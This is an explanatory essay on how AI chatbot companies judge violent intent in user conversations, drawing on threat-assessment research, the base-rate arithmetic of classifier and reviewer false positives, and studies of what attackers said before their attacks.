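# Inferring Dangerous Intent from Conversation: Lessons from Threat Assessment for Language Models

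## What threat assessment is and why AI companies now face its problem

Threat assessment is the work of identifying, investigating and managing people who may be moving towards violence against a chosen target. It grew out of the protection of politicians. Schools, universities, employers and counter-terrorism police have since adopted it. A case usually starts with something small, such as a remark that unsettles a colleague, a run of strange letters or a sudden interest in where a judge lives. The assessor has to work out, often with very little information, whether the person is getting closer to an attack, and then act on that judgement.

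Companies that run AI chatbots now have much the same job as threat assessors. People tell chatbots about their anger and revenge fantasies and ask about weapons and past massacres, and very few of them mean to hurt someone. The problem became urgent with the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, had banned the suspect's account eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had found no credible and imminent planning "based on what we could see at that time".

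Referrals, meaning reports a company makes to the police about a user on its own initiative, are now frequent. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, but published no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after she described violent ideas to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and the company reported her. In December, a coalition of American state and local prosecutors pressed AI companies for more safeguards against the planning of shootings, ABC News reported in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

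### Violence with a target chosen in advance

Threat assessors deal with targeted violence, which is planned against a person, group or place chosen in advance. Reddy and colleagues (2001), who wrote about planned attacks on schools, treat the prior choice of a target as the defining element. Impulsive violence, such as a fight outside a bar that begins with an insult and is over in minutes, leaves no trail beforehand.

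*Threat Assessment* (Borum, Fein and colleagues, 1999) describes such acts as "neither impulsive nor spontaneous". The attacker has to choose a target, a time, an approach and a means, and may also collect information about the setting or earlier attacks, or talk to other people about the idea. This takes time and leaves traces, which makes prevention possible. Chat logs look promising as evidence for the same reason, since a person who thinks an attack through with a chatbot does so in writing.

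The distinction is imperfect. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) acknowledged in *Threat Assessment*, an early statement of the method, that targeted violence can also be opportunistic, occurring when a situation makes it possible. A person can have a target in mind for months and still act because an opportunity arises.

### From predicting violence to managing a case

Courts and hospitals traditionally asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether a patient or prisoner was dangerous. Dangerousness was understood as a fixed trait that a person either had or lacked. Clinicians' predictions of violence did poorly in early studies, but Borum and colleagues think this was partly because of flaws in the studies. Researchers measured violence badly, so they counted some correct warnings as false alarms, and they could not follow up the people considered most dangerous, because nobody released them.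 Later studies had more favorable results, and the profession came to see risk as a matter of degree that depends on circumstances and changes over time.

Even the better research covered mostly convicted offenders and people with mental disorders, and mostly violence in general. Borum and colleagues doubted that it would apply to assassinations, stalking or school shootings. These acts are far rarer, and people with no criminal record or diagnosis also commit them.

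Threat assessment came from the US Secret Service, the agency that protects the president, which studied people who had attacked public figures or tried to. The approach does not rely on profiles or wait for someone to make a threat. The classic profile of the American assassin was male, which would have ruled out Lynette Fromme and Sara Jane Moore, and the great majority of people who fit any such profile never attack anyone. Fein and colleagues also distinguished *making* a threat from *posing* one. Many people who make threats pose none, and some who pose a threat never make one, a pattern the Secret Service found in its own cases. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) describes threat assessment as examining a person's behaviour and communications, not their characteristics.

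The method then spread, usually after a disaster. In June 1999, two months after the Columbine school shooting, the Secret Service and the US Department of Education began a joint study of school attacks. That work led to a guide for schools by Fein, Vossekuil and colleagues, *Threat Assessment in Schools*. After the shootings at Virginia Tech and Northern Illinois, Hollister and Scalora (2015) argued for campus threat assessment as part of broader violence prevention. A US government guide on workplace violence reprinted the text of Fein and colleagues for planners.

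A double killing in 2011 prompted Zurich to take up threat assessment. A man already known to the authorities shot his estranged wife and the head of the welfare office that dealt with the family. Since 2012, anyone in the canton has been able to turn to specialist police units, which handle cases ranging from family disputes and stalking to radicalisation and terrorism (Guldimann, Brunner and Habermeyer, 2021, *Bedrohungsmanagement*, German for "threat management"). According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the field now has professional associations, training courses and its own journal.

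Threat assessors now mainly try to work out whether someone is moving towards an attack or away from one, and what would change their course, rather than to forecast who will be violent. Fein and colleagues list three functions: identifying a possible attacker, assessing the risk that this person poses to a given target at a given time, and managing both the person and the risk. The response might be prosecution, admission to hospital, better locks for the target, or help with finding work, on the theory that a person with good prospects has less reason to brood on a grievance. A case stays open until the person no longer seems to pose a threat, and the assessor then records what could renew the danger.

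The timescale also differs. Guldimann and colleagues observe that a court expert typically forecasts one to three years ahead, while a threat assessor is concerned with the coming days and weeks and may have to form a view within hours. Assessors have to open cases before any crime has occurred. This is tolerable partly because the first step can be mild. In Zurich, it is often a voluntary conversation with two plain-clothes officers, who gather information and may also lower the risk by talking to the person. But Fein and colleagues warn that an interview may push a desperate, suicidal stalker into acting before "they put me away".

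Threat assessment is hard to evaluate because assessors also manage the cases they assess. If an assessor intervenes and no attack follows, the intervention may have worked, or the person may never have intended to attack.

### Four things that people call intent

Talk of a user's "intent" runs together several different states. Suppose a manager has fired a man who blames him for wrecking his life.

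- A violent thought: he pictures the manager dead. The picture may please him or horrify him.
- A stated wish: he tells someone, or types, that he wants the manager dead.
- A plan: he has settled at least some of the questions of where, when and how.
- Preparation: he acts on it. He buys a gun, say, or follows the manager's car to learn the route home.

Weston and Calhoun (2022), in *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent*, place such states on a path from grievance to the idea of violence, then to research and planning, preparation, a breach of the target's security and the attack. They say every planned attack follows this path. This does not mean that everyone who takes the first steps will take the rest.

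The four states also do not always occur together. A person can state a wish without having a plan, or prepare for months without saying anything. Preparation is the most telling of the four, but Weston and Calhoun caution that buying a firearm or asking about a target's routine does not prove violent intent, and that most behaviour of this kind is lawful. Its meaning depends on context. Practice at a shooting range may be a hobby, but it is more concerning if the person is shooting at a photograph of their manager.

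A chat can contain a user's real thoughts, wishes and plans, or fiction that is indistinguishable from them. Most preparation happens outside the chat, but research can happen within it. A man who asks a chatbot how to find out when his former manager leaves the office may be revealing a plan, and a useful answer would help him carry it out. Unlike a colleague who overhears a remark, a chatbot can therefore receive evidence of planning and assist with it in the same exchange.

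### Five decisions inside an AI service

Fein and colleagues tell investigators to draw on four kinds of source: interviews with the person, material the person has written or collected, people who know them (relatives, coworkers, landlords, earlier victims), and police, court and health records. An AI company has only part of the written material, and not everyone in the company who has to make a decision sees even that. It can question the user only through the chatbot, and it normally has no access to the other two kinds of source. The outline below follows OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026); other companies may have different procedures.

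The first decision is how the model answers. It has seconds to choose whether to help fully, help in part, refuse, or try to calm the user and point to support. It works from the conversation so far, but a question that looks harmless alone may look worrying beside something the user wrote last week. OpenAI therefore now has a separate model write "safety summaries", short notes on earlier worrying context that ChatGPT can draw on for a limited time. The notes are imperfect, with an average score of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) also acknowledges that the effects of the model's safety training can weaken as a chat gets longer. The model cannot check who the user is or whether the story is true, but it can ask the user questions, which nobody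 else in the company normally can.

Software flagging is separate from the model's reply, and a model can answer well in a chat that no one ever flags. OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that assign a message, conversation or account to a category, such as possible planning of violence) and other tools over users' content and behaviour. These tools can cover more text than any staff could read, but they are weak at interpreting meaning, and OpenAI accepts that they may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. Detection usually leads only to a warning or a blocked reply, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

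A human reviewer then examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, within limits that protect the user's privacy. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or escalate it for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Reviewers bring judgement, but they cannot call the user's relatives or look up court records, and they see a conversation the software missed only if someone reports it. There may also be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

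Next, the company decides whether to restrict the account, using the reviewer's evidence and anything the user says in an appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700, or 3%. This figure doesn't measure how many bans were mistaken, because some users never appeal and the company judges its own decisions. A ban denies the person a tool, but it also prevents the company from observing someone it has just judged to be worrying, when a threat assessor would normally want to keep watching.

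The last decision is whether to tell the police. OpenAI does so when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The version of Anthropic's privacy policy in force since July 2026 allows disclosure on a good-faith belief that it is reasonably necessary for certain purposes, as the critical forum post *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026) points out. The police can do most of what the company cannot, such as knock on the door, talk to the family, and check for weapons and earlier complaints. But they start from what the company sends. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT to discuss a plan to kill his son. His lawyer, who denies the charge, argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's queries and not the chatbot's replies, Rijo reports. If that is right, it would have been hard for investigators to tell a plan from a story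 that the chatbot was helping to write.

### Words for measuring a flag

Later sections use four statistical terms to evaluate such systems. The *base rate* is the share of real cases in a population, such as the share of all users who are planning an attack. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real cases that a test flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the test flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real.

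A classifier's precision depends on what counts as a real case. Stated wishes to hurt someone are much more common than preparation for an attack, so a classifier's precision in detecting such wishes is a poor guide to its precision in detecting preparation.

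## Why accurate tests fail when violence is rare

Suppose a classifier flags 99% of the users who are planning an attack and only 1% of everyone else. If attackers are rare enough, nearly all the users it flags will be harmless, because the 1% applies to a far larger group than the 99% does.

### How the base rate determines precision

Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Among N users, b × N are real cases, and the test flags a share s of them. The other (1 − b) × N users are harmless, and the test flags a share f of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

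precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, written for a test.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of real cases with the number of harmless ones. A base rate of one in a hundred means odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is s / f: how many times likelier the test is to flag a real case than a harmless one. Then:

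odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends this form as simpler. It also separates what the test contributes from what the population contributes. A classifier with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 99, which is strong evidence by ordinary standards, but whether it is strong enough depends on the odds before the test.

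### A hundred planners among a hundred million users

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, so the base rate is one in a million. The company runs the classifier once on every account.

The classifier flags 99 of the 100 planners. It also flags 1% of the 99,999,900 harmless users, or 999,999 people. So it flags about a million people in total, and roughly one in 10,000 of them is a planner. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by the likelihood ratio of 99 gives the same result, odds of 1 to 10,101.

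The invented error rates are realistic for a good system. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports 99.2% sensitivity and a 1.0% false positive rate for violence towards others on its own test set.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a classifier that caught every planner would add only one correct flag to the million. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 99 of the almost 100 million harmless users, a rate of about one in a million. As a rule of thumb, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

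A false-positive rate of one in a million would be ten thousand times lower than 1%, and it would be hard to confirm. By the statistical rule of three, if a test wrongly flags none of n harmless accounts, its true false-positive rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore require testing three million harmless accounts without a single false positive.

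The example also understates false alarms because it tests each user only once. Software often scores each message or conversation separately, so a harmless user's chance of being flagged at least once grows with use. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, and its errors were unrelated to one another, a harmless user with 50 conversations would have about a 40% chance of at least one flag.

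### Adding a human reviewer

Companies such as OpenAI have staff review a flag before anyone reports the user. The invented example can include such a reviewer, who keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 99 | 999,999 | about 1 in 10,000 |
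| After human review | 89 | 10,000 | about 1 in 113 |

The review has a likelihood ratio of 90, so it improves the odds by that factor. It also misses ten planners whom the classifier had caught. If the company reported every remaining account to the police, it would report about 112 harmless people for each planner.

At five minutes each, reviewing a million flags takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 45 people.

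A reviewer in this position could dismiss every flag and be right 9,999 times in 10,000. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software flagged the suspect's account, but the company decided not to report it to the police, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). With numbers like those in the example, that decision would be correct for almost every account a reviewer sees, so a review team with an excellent record could still miss a real case that becomes widely known.

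### When the same words mislead both software and reviewer

The figure of one in 113 assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which is probably false. Multiplying by 99 and then by 90 is valid only if the reviewer is no more likely to flag a harmless user whom the software has flagged than any other harmless user.

But the reviewer reads the same text as the software. If a crime writer drafts a killer's monologue in the first person, the software may mistake the writer for someone planning an attack, and the reviewer then has to judge the same monologue. The million harmless people the software has flagged are the ones who sound most like attackers, so a reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of ordinary chats will wrongly flag a larger share of theirs. If the reviewer keeps 20% of them flagged, 200,000 harmless accounts remain, and only about one in 2,200 of the remaining accounts belongs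 to a real attacker. If the reviewer agrees with the software every time, the review removes no false alarms.

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) suggests how large this effect can be in another kind of detection. It describes a scam detector that wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary harmless conversations, and five of 76 (6.6%) harmless conversations written to resemble the openings of scams, such as a message to a wrong number. With so few conversations, the true rate for these look-alikes could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, but the difference is in the expected direction. The higher rate matters because look-alikes make up most of what remains after a first filter.

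*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports how often flags for hostility towards the chatbot were right in real chat traffic. When a moderation classifier flagged a message and a lexicon of telltale words did not, the classifier was right 8.1% of the time. When both flagged it, they were right 35.0% of the time, so almost two in three of those flags were still wrong. The second check raised the odds that a flag was right about sixfold, compared with ninetyfold for the invented reviewer. A human reviewer should do better than a word list, which is a much cruder check. A company would have to measure how much better on flagged chats, because a reviewer's error rate on ordinary chats doesn't apply to flagged ones.

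The two stages may not be independent for real cases either. The planners the software catches are probably explicit, and a reviewer may recognise more than 90% of them. A planner who writes carefully is likely to get past both stages, and neither will record the miss.

The remedy is a second check that uses different information. The surrounding conversation and the user's earlier chats may make it obvious that the user is writing a novel, but they are only partly different information because the same person wrote them. A gun purchase or a complaint from a former partner comes from outside the chat, and an innocent explanation for the user's words does not make either more likely.

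### From hospital tests to preventive confinement

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they were using questionnaires and cut-off scores to diagnose patients and predict their outcomes. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If 95% of patients recover, predicting recovery for everyone is right 95% of the time, so an efficient test must be right more often than that. Meehl and Rosen complained that this standard was difficult or impossible to apply to most published tests because base rates were "virtually never reported".

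According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that clinicians tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy, as if "most attackers do this" meant "most people who do this are attackers". Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, later wrote out the algebraic proofs that Meehl and Rosen had only alluded to.

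The invented classifier fails their standard because it makes a million mistakes, while a rule that no user is ever planning an attack would make only 100. But the standard counts every mistake as equally bad, and most people would say that missing a mass shooter is worse than flagging an innocent account for a second look.

Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary airport metal detector that catches 99.9% of armed passengers and stays silent for 90% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in a thousand is armed, 99% of its alarms are false, and a detector that never sounded would be right more often. Airports keep the machine anyway because a false alarm inconveniences the passenger very little. A more intrusive response would change the balance. If every belt buckle led to a full search, Mossman observes, passengers would have to arrive hours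 early. He recalls being searched before a flight in 1972, when metal detectors were not yet in general use, because security staff decided that he fitted the profile of a hijacker.

Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, applied the arithmetic to the most severe response, the confinement of mentally ill people whom doctors considered dangerous. They supposed that one person in a thousand will kill, and that an exceptionally good test correctly classifies 95% of killers and 95% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would pick out 95 of the 100 killers along with 4,995 people who would never kill anyone. The law holds that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Livermore and his coauthors asked how anyone who accepts this could confine more than fifty harmless people to stop one killer.

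They also did not think that even a much better test would settle whether to confine someone, since people do not ordinarily accept a forecast as a reason to take away a person's liberty. Social data could already identify groups of whom 50% to 80% would soon commit crimes, they wrote, and society left those people free until they did, yet it confined mentally ill people on far weaker predictions.

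One of their premises is out of date. They expected privacy to keep experts from getting the data they needed to look for killers in the general population, and they took it as obvious that society would not consent to testing everyone. AI companies already hold their users' conversations and run software over them. This removes the practical obstacle to mass screening but does not change the arithmetic of false positives. The moral argument against screening is weaker for a chatbot company than for a hospital, at least at the early stages, because a flag that only leads a person to read the conversation does not confine anyone. The argument becomes stronger as the consequences become more serious, such as when a flag leads to a visit from armed police.

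### How common planned violence is in chats

The example above used an invented figure for the share of users who are planning an attack. The real share is unknown, but there are published estimates for mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Star reported 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people.

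OpenAI warns that these figures may change materially, because small differences in method have a large effect on the total when events are this rare. It also makes the base-rate argument in a footnote, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

No AI company has published a comparable figure for planned violence. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which may or may not contain one. Companies do publish counts of their own decisions. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its 200-odd referrals in a quarter, and that number depends on where the company sets its threshold. Anthropic (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but that total covers every kind of breach, including use from countries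 where the company offers no service.

Counting flags doesn't solve the problem either. In the study of hostility and other mistreatment of chatbots, the detectors flagged 3.00% of users' messages, but the estimate fell to 0.90% after the researchers corrected for the detectors' errors. For something as rare as a planned attack, almost all the flags would be wrong.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) defines messages in which a user expresses intent to harm others. The definition covers threats, plans and mere desires, as well as routine violence such as spanking a child, but excludes fiction, roleplay and past intentions. This suits the study's purpose of describing conversations that have become delusional, but we could learn little about attacks from a count based on it. The chat logs are also a selected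 sample, so they cannot provide a base rate for ordinary users.

Rarity is the harder obstacle. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) gives a careful estimate of missed risk, based on 20,000 conversations drawn at random from consenting users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. To put an upper limit on how much risk their system missed, the researchers had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. If such a review finds no missed cases, the rule of three puts the true rate below 0.5%. That limit is useful for suicide risk on a mental health service, but in a population of 100 million it would allow for up to half a million missed cases, and the invented example contains only 100 planners.

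OpenAI could count explicit indicators of violent planning much as it counts those of suicidal planning. The count would be useful, but it would measure only what people type. To learn how many of them were really planning violence, someone would have to find out what they did afterward.

The system's performance depends heavily on the missing base rate. If 10,000 of the 100 million users were planning attacks instead of 100, the same classifier and reviewer, again with independent errors, would leave about 8,900 real cases and 10,000 false ones, so nearly half of the accounts left after review would be real cases. Anyone who calls such a system hopeless or reliable is therefore guessing about the base rate, and usually also about what counts as a case.

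### People whom somebody has already reported

Threat assessors usually reply that they assess people whom a colleague, a teacher or a frightened relative has already reported, not whole populations. The base rate of violence is much higher among those people. On this view, the arithmetic is an argument against mass screening and has little to do with casework.

The reply is largely right. The table below applies the same classifier, with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, to groups with different base rates.

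| Group | Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Planners in the invented example | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| People with a rare disease | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% | about 1 in 8 |
| Psychiatric inpatients who become seriously violent | 25% | about 97 in 100 |

Even a mediocre test performs fairly well when the base rate is high. Mossman imagines an instrument that catches 75% of the patients who will become violent and wrongly flags 25% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of only 3. He applies it to 320 inpatients, a quarter of whom will do something seriously violent, which is a fairly typical rate in studies of such patients. It flags 120 of them, and 60 of those become violent. Half of the flags are right, although the test's likelihood ratio is about one-thirtieth that of the classifier whose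 flags were right once in 10,000.

Mossman argues that this result would change little about what staff do. Of the 200 patients the instrument marks as low risk, 20 also become violent. No sensible clinician would ignore a one-in-ten chance of serious violence, so staff would take precautions with both groups.

The reply also depends on how much a report from another person raises the base rate, and a modest rise is not enough. Livermore and colleagues considered a group in which killers were five times as common as in the general population. Their 95% test would still have picked out about ten harmless people for every dangerous one. A report would have to raise the base rate ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred, before half of the invented classifier's flags would be correct. An increase that large may be realistic for a man whose wife has found a list of names and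 a new rifle, but it is much less likely for a student whose essay upset a teacher. Mossman's 25% does not apply here because it refers to any serious violence by hospital patients, and planned attacks are far rarer.

A report is effectively an informal first test by the people around the person. It produces false positives, and it misses anyone whose friends notice nothing or keep quiet. It is still valuable because it draws on information outside a chat log, such as how the person has changed since losing a job, so its errors are less likely to coincide with those of a later assessment.

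A reviewer at an AI company does work that falls between screening and casework. The reviewer examines one account and makes a decision about one person, as in casework, but software has usually picked that account from among all users. In the invented example, that selection raises the base rate only to one in 10,000. A company would do well to keep these accounts separate from those reported by a relative or another user, because the same worrying sentence is more likely to indicate real danger in a reported account.

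In the invented example, the odds that a user is dangerous are still only about 1 to 112 after both the classifier and the reviewer have flagged the account. One more fact from outside the chat, with a likelihood ratio of around 100, would bring the odds close to even. The police can look for such a fact, but the company usually can't. The company therefore has to decide whether to involve the police while the odds are still more than 100 to 1 that the user is harmless.

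## What attackers said beforehand, and what others say without attacking

A reviewer at an AI company usually has little more than a user's words to judge by. Most researchers who study what attackers say beforehand start with people who have already attacked and work back through police files, court records, diaries and the memories of people who knew them. Their findings describe attackers fairly well but are a poor guide to whether a particular remark should worry anyone, because most of these researchers never studied people who said similar things and didn't attack.

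### Making a threat and posing one

Between 1992 and 1997, the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public official or public figure in the United States from 1949 to 1996. They were involved in 74 attacks and near-attacks. The researchers collected records, interviewed some of the attackers, and concentrated on what an investigator could have found out in advance.

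Fein and Vossekuil (2000), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, report that none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Of all 83 people studied, fewer than a tenth had made a direct threat to the target or to a law enforcement agency. Yet two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

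The distinction between making a threat and posing one rests largely on these figures. *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, by Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues, defines making a threat as communicating an intent to harm the target, and posing a threat as behaving in ways that indicate thinking about an attack, planning it or building the capacity for it. An investigator who waits for an explicit threat will therefore miss most of the people who pose one.

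Two cases in Fein and Vossekuil's guide show how differently such statements can reach the police. In 1988 an anonymous writer sent a threat directly to a presidential candidate, ordering him to drop out of the race and claiming to have stood within range of him at a rally with a gun. The writer added, "I didn't shoot this time." In the other case, a woman whose walls were covered with posters of a film actor told a neighbour that she and the actor would both be dead in a week. The neighbour repeated this to a man who had once repaired the woman's toilet, and he called the police after reading that the actor was coming to town.

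With only 43 attackers, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, by the rule of three. The count also leaves out anyone who was stopped because they made a threat. Vossekuil and colleagues point out that a prompt response may have prevented or deterred many people who made threats from attacking, so they advise investigators to look into every threat.

The result has held up for public figures. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* describes an update of the project that covered 58 attackers, only about 5% of whom had threatened the target directly. Many of the earlier attackers had craved attention, but almost none of the later ones wanted fame.

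Attackers seem more likely to threaten or confront their target beforehand when the target is not a public figure. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI study of 63 people who opened fire in public places, found that 22 of the 40 who had a specific target (55%) had threatened or confronted that target first, nearly always in person. Warnings may be just as common before killings of partners. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* (Rumpf, Horn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 publications and found that the killer had told the victim or others of an intent to kill the victim in anywhere from 20% to 74% of cases.

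This is probably because threats serve different purposes in the two settings. A written threat to a senator brings guards and police, which a person planning an attack wants to avoid. A man who threatens his wife is often already using fear to control her, and the threat is part of the violence. So if a user types that he has told his ex-wife he will kill her, a model should not judge him less dangerous because of a finding about assassins.

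### Letters to members of Congress

A few researchers studied people who had written to politicians, and compared those who later tried to get near the politician with those who did not. They studied these approaches because attacks on public figures are too rare for such a comparison. Approaches are far more common, and almost every form of attack requires one.

In *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Members of the United States Congress*, Dietz, Matthews and colleagues (1991) compared two groups of 43 letter writers, one that had pursued an encounter and one that had not. They found 17 factors associated with pursuit. Writers who made threats were significantly less likely to pursue an encounter than those whose letters were inappropriate but not threatening, regardless of the kind of threat or the harm threatened. The researchers also examined about 1,800 letters that 214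 people had sent to Hollywood celebrities, and found no association between making threats and pursuing an encounter.

*An epidemiological assessment of problematic contacts to members of Congress* (2002) found the same pattern in a much larger set of 4,387 cases of threatening or otherwise problematic contact. The people who approached were less likely to have used threatening language and less likely to have complained about government policy, but substantially more likely to have asked for help.

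These comparisons show that hostile words are a bad predictor of who approaches a politician, but they don't establish whether such words predict who attacks. People approach politicians for many reasons, and someone who visits for help with a pension has no reason to make threats. Threats could therefore be associated with fewer visits overall and still predict which few visits end in violence.

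### How many attackers told somebody

Leakage means telling a third party of an intent to harm a target, and threat assessors treat it as one of eight warning behaviours. It is far more common before attacks on public figures than a direct threat is. The main American studies give these rates:

| Attackers or attacks | Share with leakage | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 83 people who attacked public figures or came close, 1949–1996 | about 67% | Speech or writing that suggested they were considering an attack, including diaries |
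| 37 school attacks | 81% | At least one other person knew beforehand |
| 63 active shooters, 2000–2013 | 56% | Any clue to violent intent given to a third party, including hints and boasts |
| 170 perpetrators of mass public shootings, 1966–2019 | 46.5% | Any statement to a third party of an intent to do harm |

The school figure comes from the Safe School Initiative, the joint study the Secret Service and the Department of Education began after Columbine. Its final report also found that only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* (Fiedler, Sommer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 82% of the student bystanders in later interviews got their information directly from the attacker.

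Some of the spread in the table reflects real differences between attackers. Younger attackers more often reveal their intent beforehand. Peterson and colleagues found leakage by 18 of 21 mass shooters aged 20 or under, compared with 61 of 149 older ones. Silver and colleagues found it in seven of the eight active shooters under 18 and about half of the adults.

The rest of the difference comes from definitions and sources. A diary counts in the first row even if nobody read it before the attack. The FBI's researchers used a broad definition and worked almost entirely from police files. Two people coded each case separately, then a third reviewed it. The researchers kept only 63 of 160 incidents, largely those with detailed enough files, and these tended to have more deaths. Peterson and colleagues used a narrower definition and public records, so they missed anything a friend heard but never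 repeated to a reporter or a court.

All of these rates are probably too low in one respect, because they leave out people who leaked a plan and were stopped. The attackers left to study are those who kept quiet or whom people ignored. Hindsight raises the rates. After a shooting, a colleague remembers an odd joke they would otherwise have forgotten, and a researcher records it as leakage.

Attackers' leaks were often vague. Of the 79 mass shooters in Peterson and colleagues' sample who leaked, 35 spoke specifically of a shooting and 44 only of violence in general, so about one in five of all 170 shooters in the sample had told anybody about a shooting. One active shooter in the FBI's sample talked to a gas station clerk about killing "a family". Of the 40 in that sample who had a specific target, 16 had leaked an intent to harm that target.

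Most of this leakage was also spoken. In Peterson and colleagues' data, 52 of the 79 leaked in person and ten online, though the period studied begins decades before social media. In Silver and colleagues' 63 cases, someone had noticed worrying speech in 60 and worrying behaviour online in ten. Both datasets end before people began to confide in chatbots. A chat resembles both a diary and a conversation with a friend, so applying either study's rate to it would be a guess.

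### Leakage, suicide and requests for help

Some people think attackers leak because they want attention, and that the leak is the start of a performance. Others see it as a cry for help from someone who is suicidal and losing hope. The difference matters in practice because arrest or expulsion might suit someone who wants attention but make a suicidal person worse.

Among the 170 cases Peterson and colleagues studied, 35 of the 53 shooters who had been suicidal before the attack had leaked (66%), compared with 15 of the 47 with no sign of suicidality (32%). Prior counselling had an even stronger link to leakage, with 36 of the 49 shooters who had received it leaking. After adjusting for age, location, region, year and several mental health factors, the researchers estimated that prior counselling was associated with 7 times the odds of leakage, and earlier suicidality with 3.7 times the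 odds. Shooters whose psychosis played a part in the crime leaked less.

There was less support for the idea that shooters leak their plans to get attention. Shooters who had planned heavily, staged their crime as a performance or studied earlier massacres leaked more often in the raw counts. But these links disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the other factors, and they concluded that leakage is better understood as a cry for help.

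That conclusion is plausible, and it fits the requests for help that members of Congress received from people who later approached them. But the evidence for it is weaker than the odds ratios suggest. The 95% confidence interval for counselling runs from 2.0 to 24.8, and the interval for suicidality starts at 1.0, an odds ratio that would mean no link.

The association between counselling and leaking may also partly reflect how thoroughly journalists investigated each shooter. Peterson and colleagues coded missing mental health information as "no", so a shooter whose life had been investigated closely would be more likely to be recorded as having had counselling and as having leaked, even if the two were unrelated. Shooters who leaked also killed more people, 8.5 on average against 6.1, and they note that shootings with more deaths get more coverage.

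Even if the link is real, it only distinguishes attackers who talked beforehand from attackers who stayed silent, so it can't be used to tell which suicidal people will attack, and far more of them will not. Silver and colleagues cite a survey in which 4% of American adults, or about ten million people, had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. A user who writes about both killing himself and hurting others needs help whichever explanation is right, and that need is a better reason to respond to what he says about suicide than any prediction of violence.

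### The people who say it and never attack

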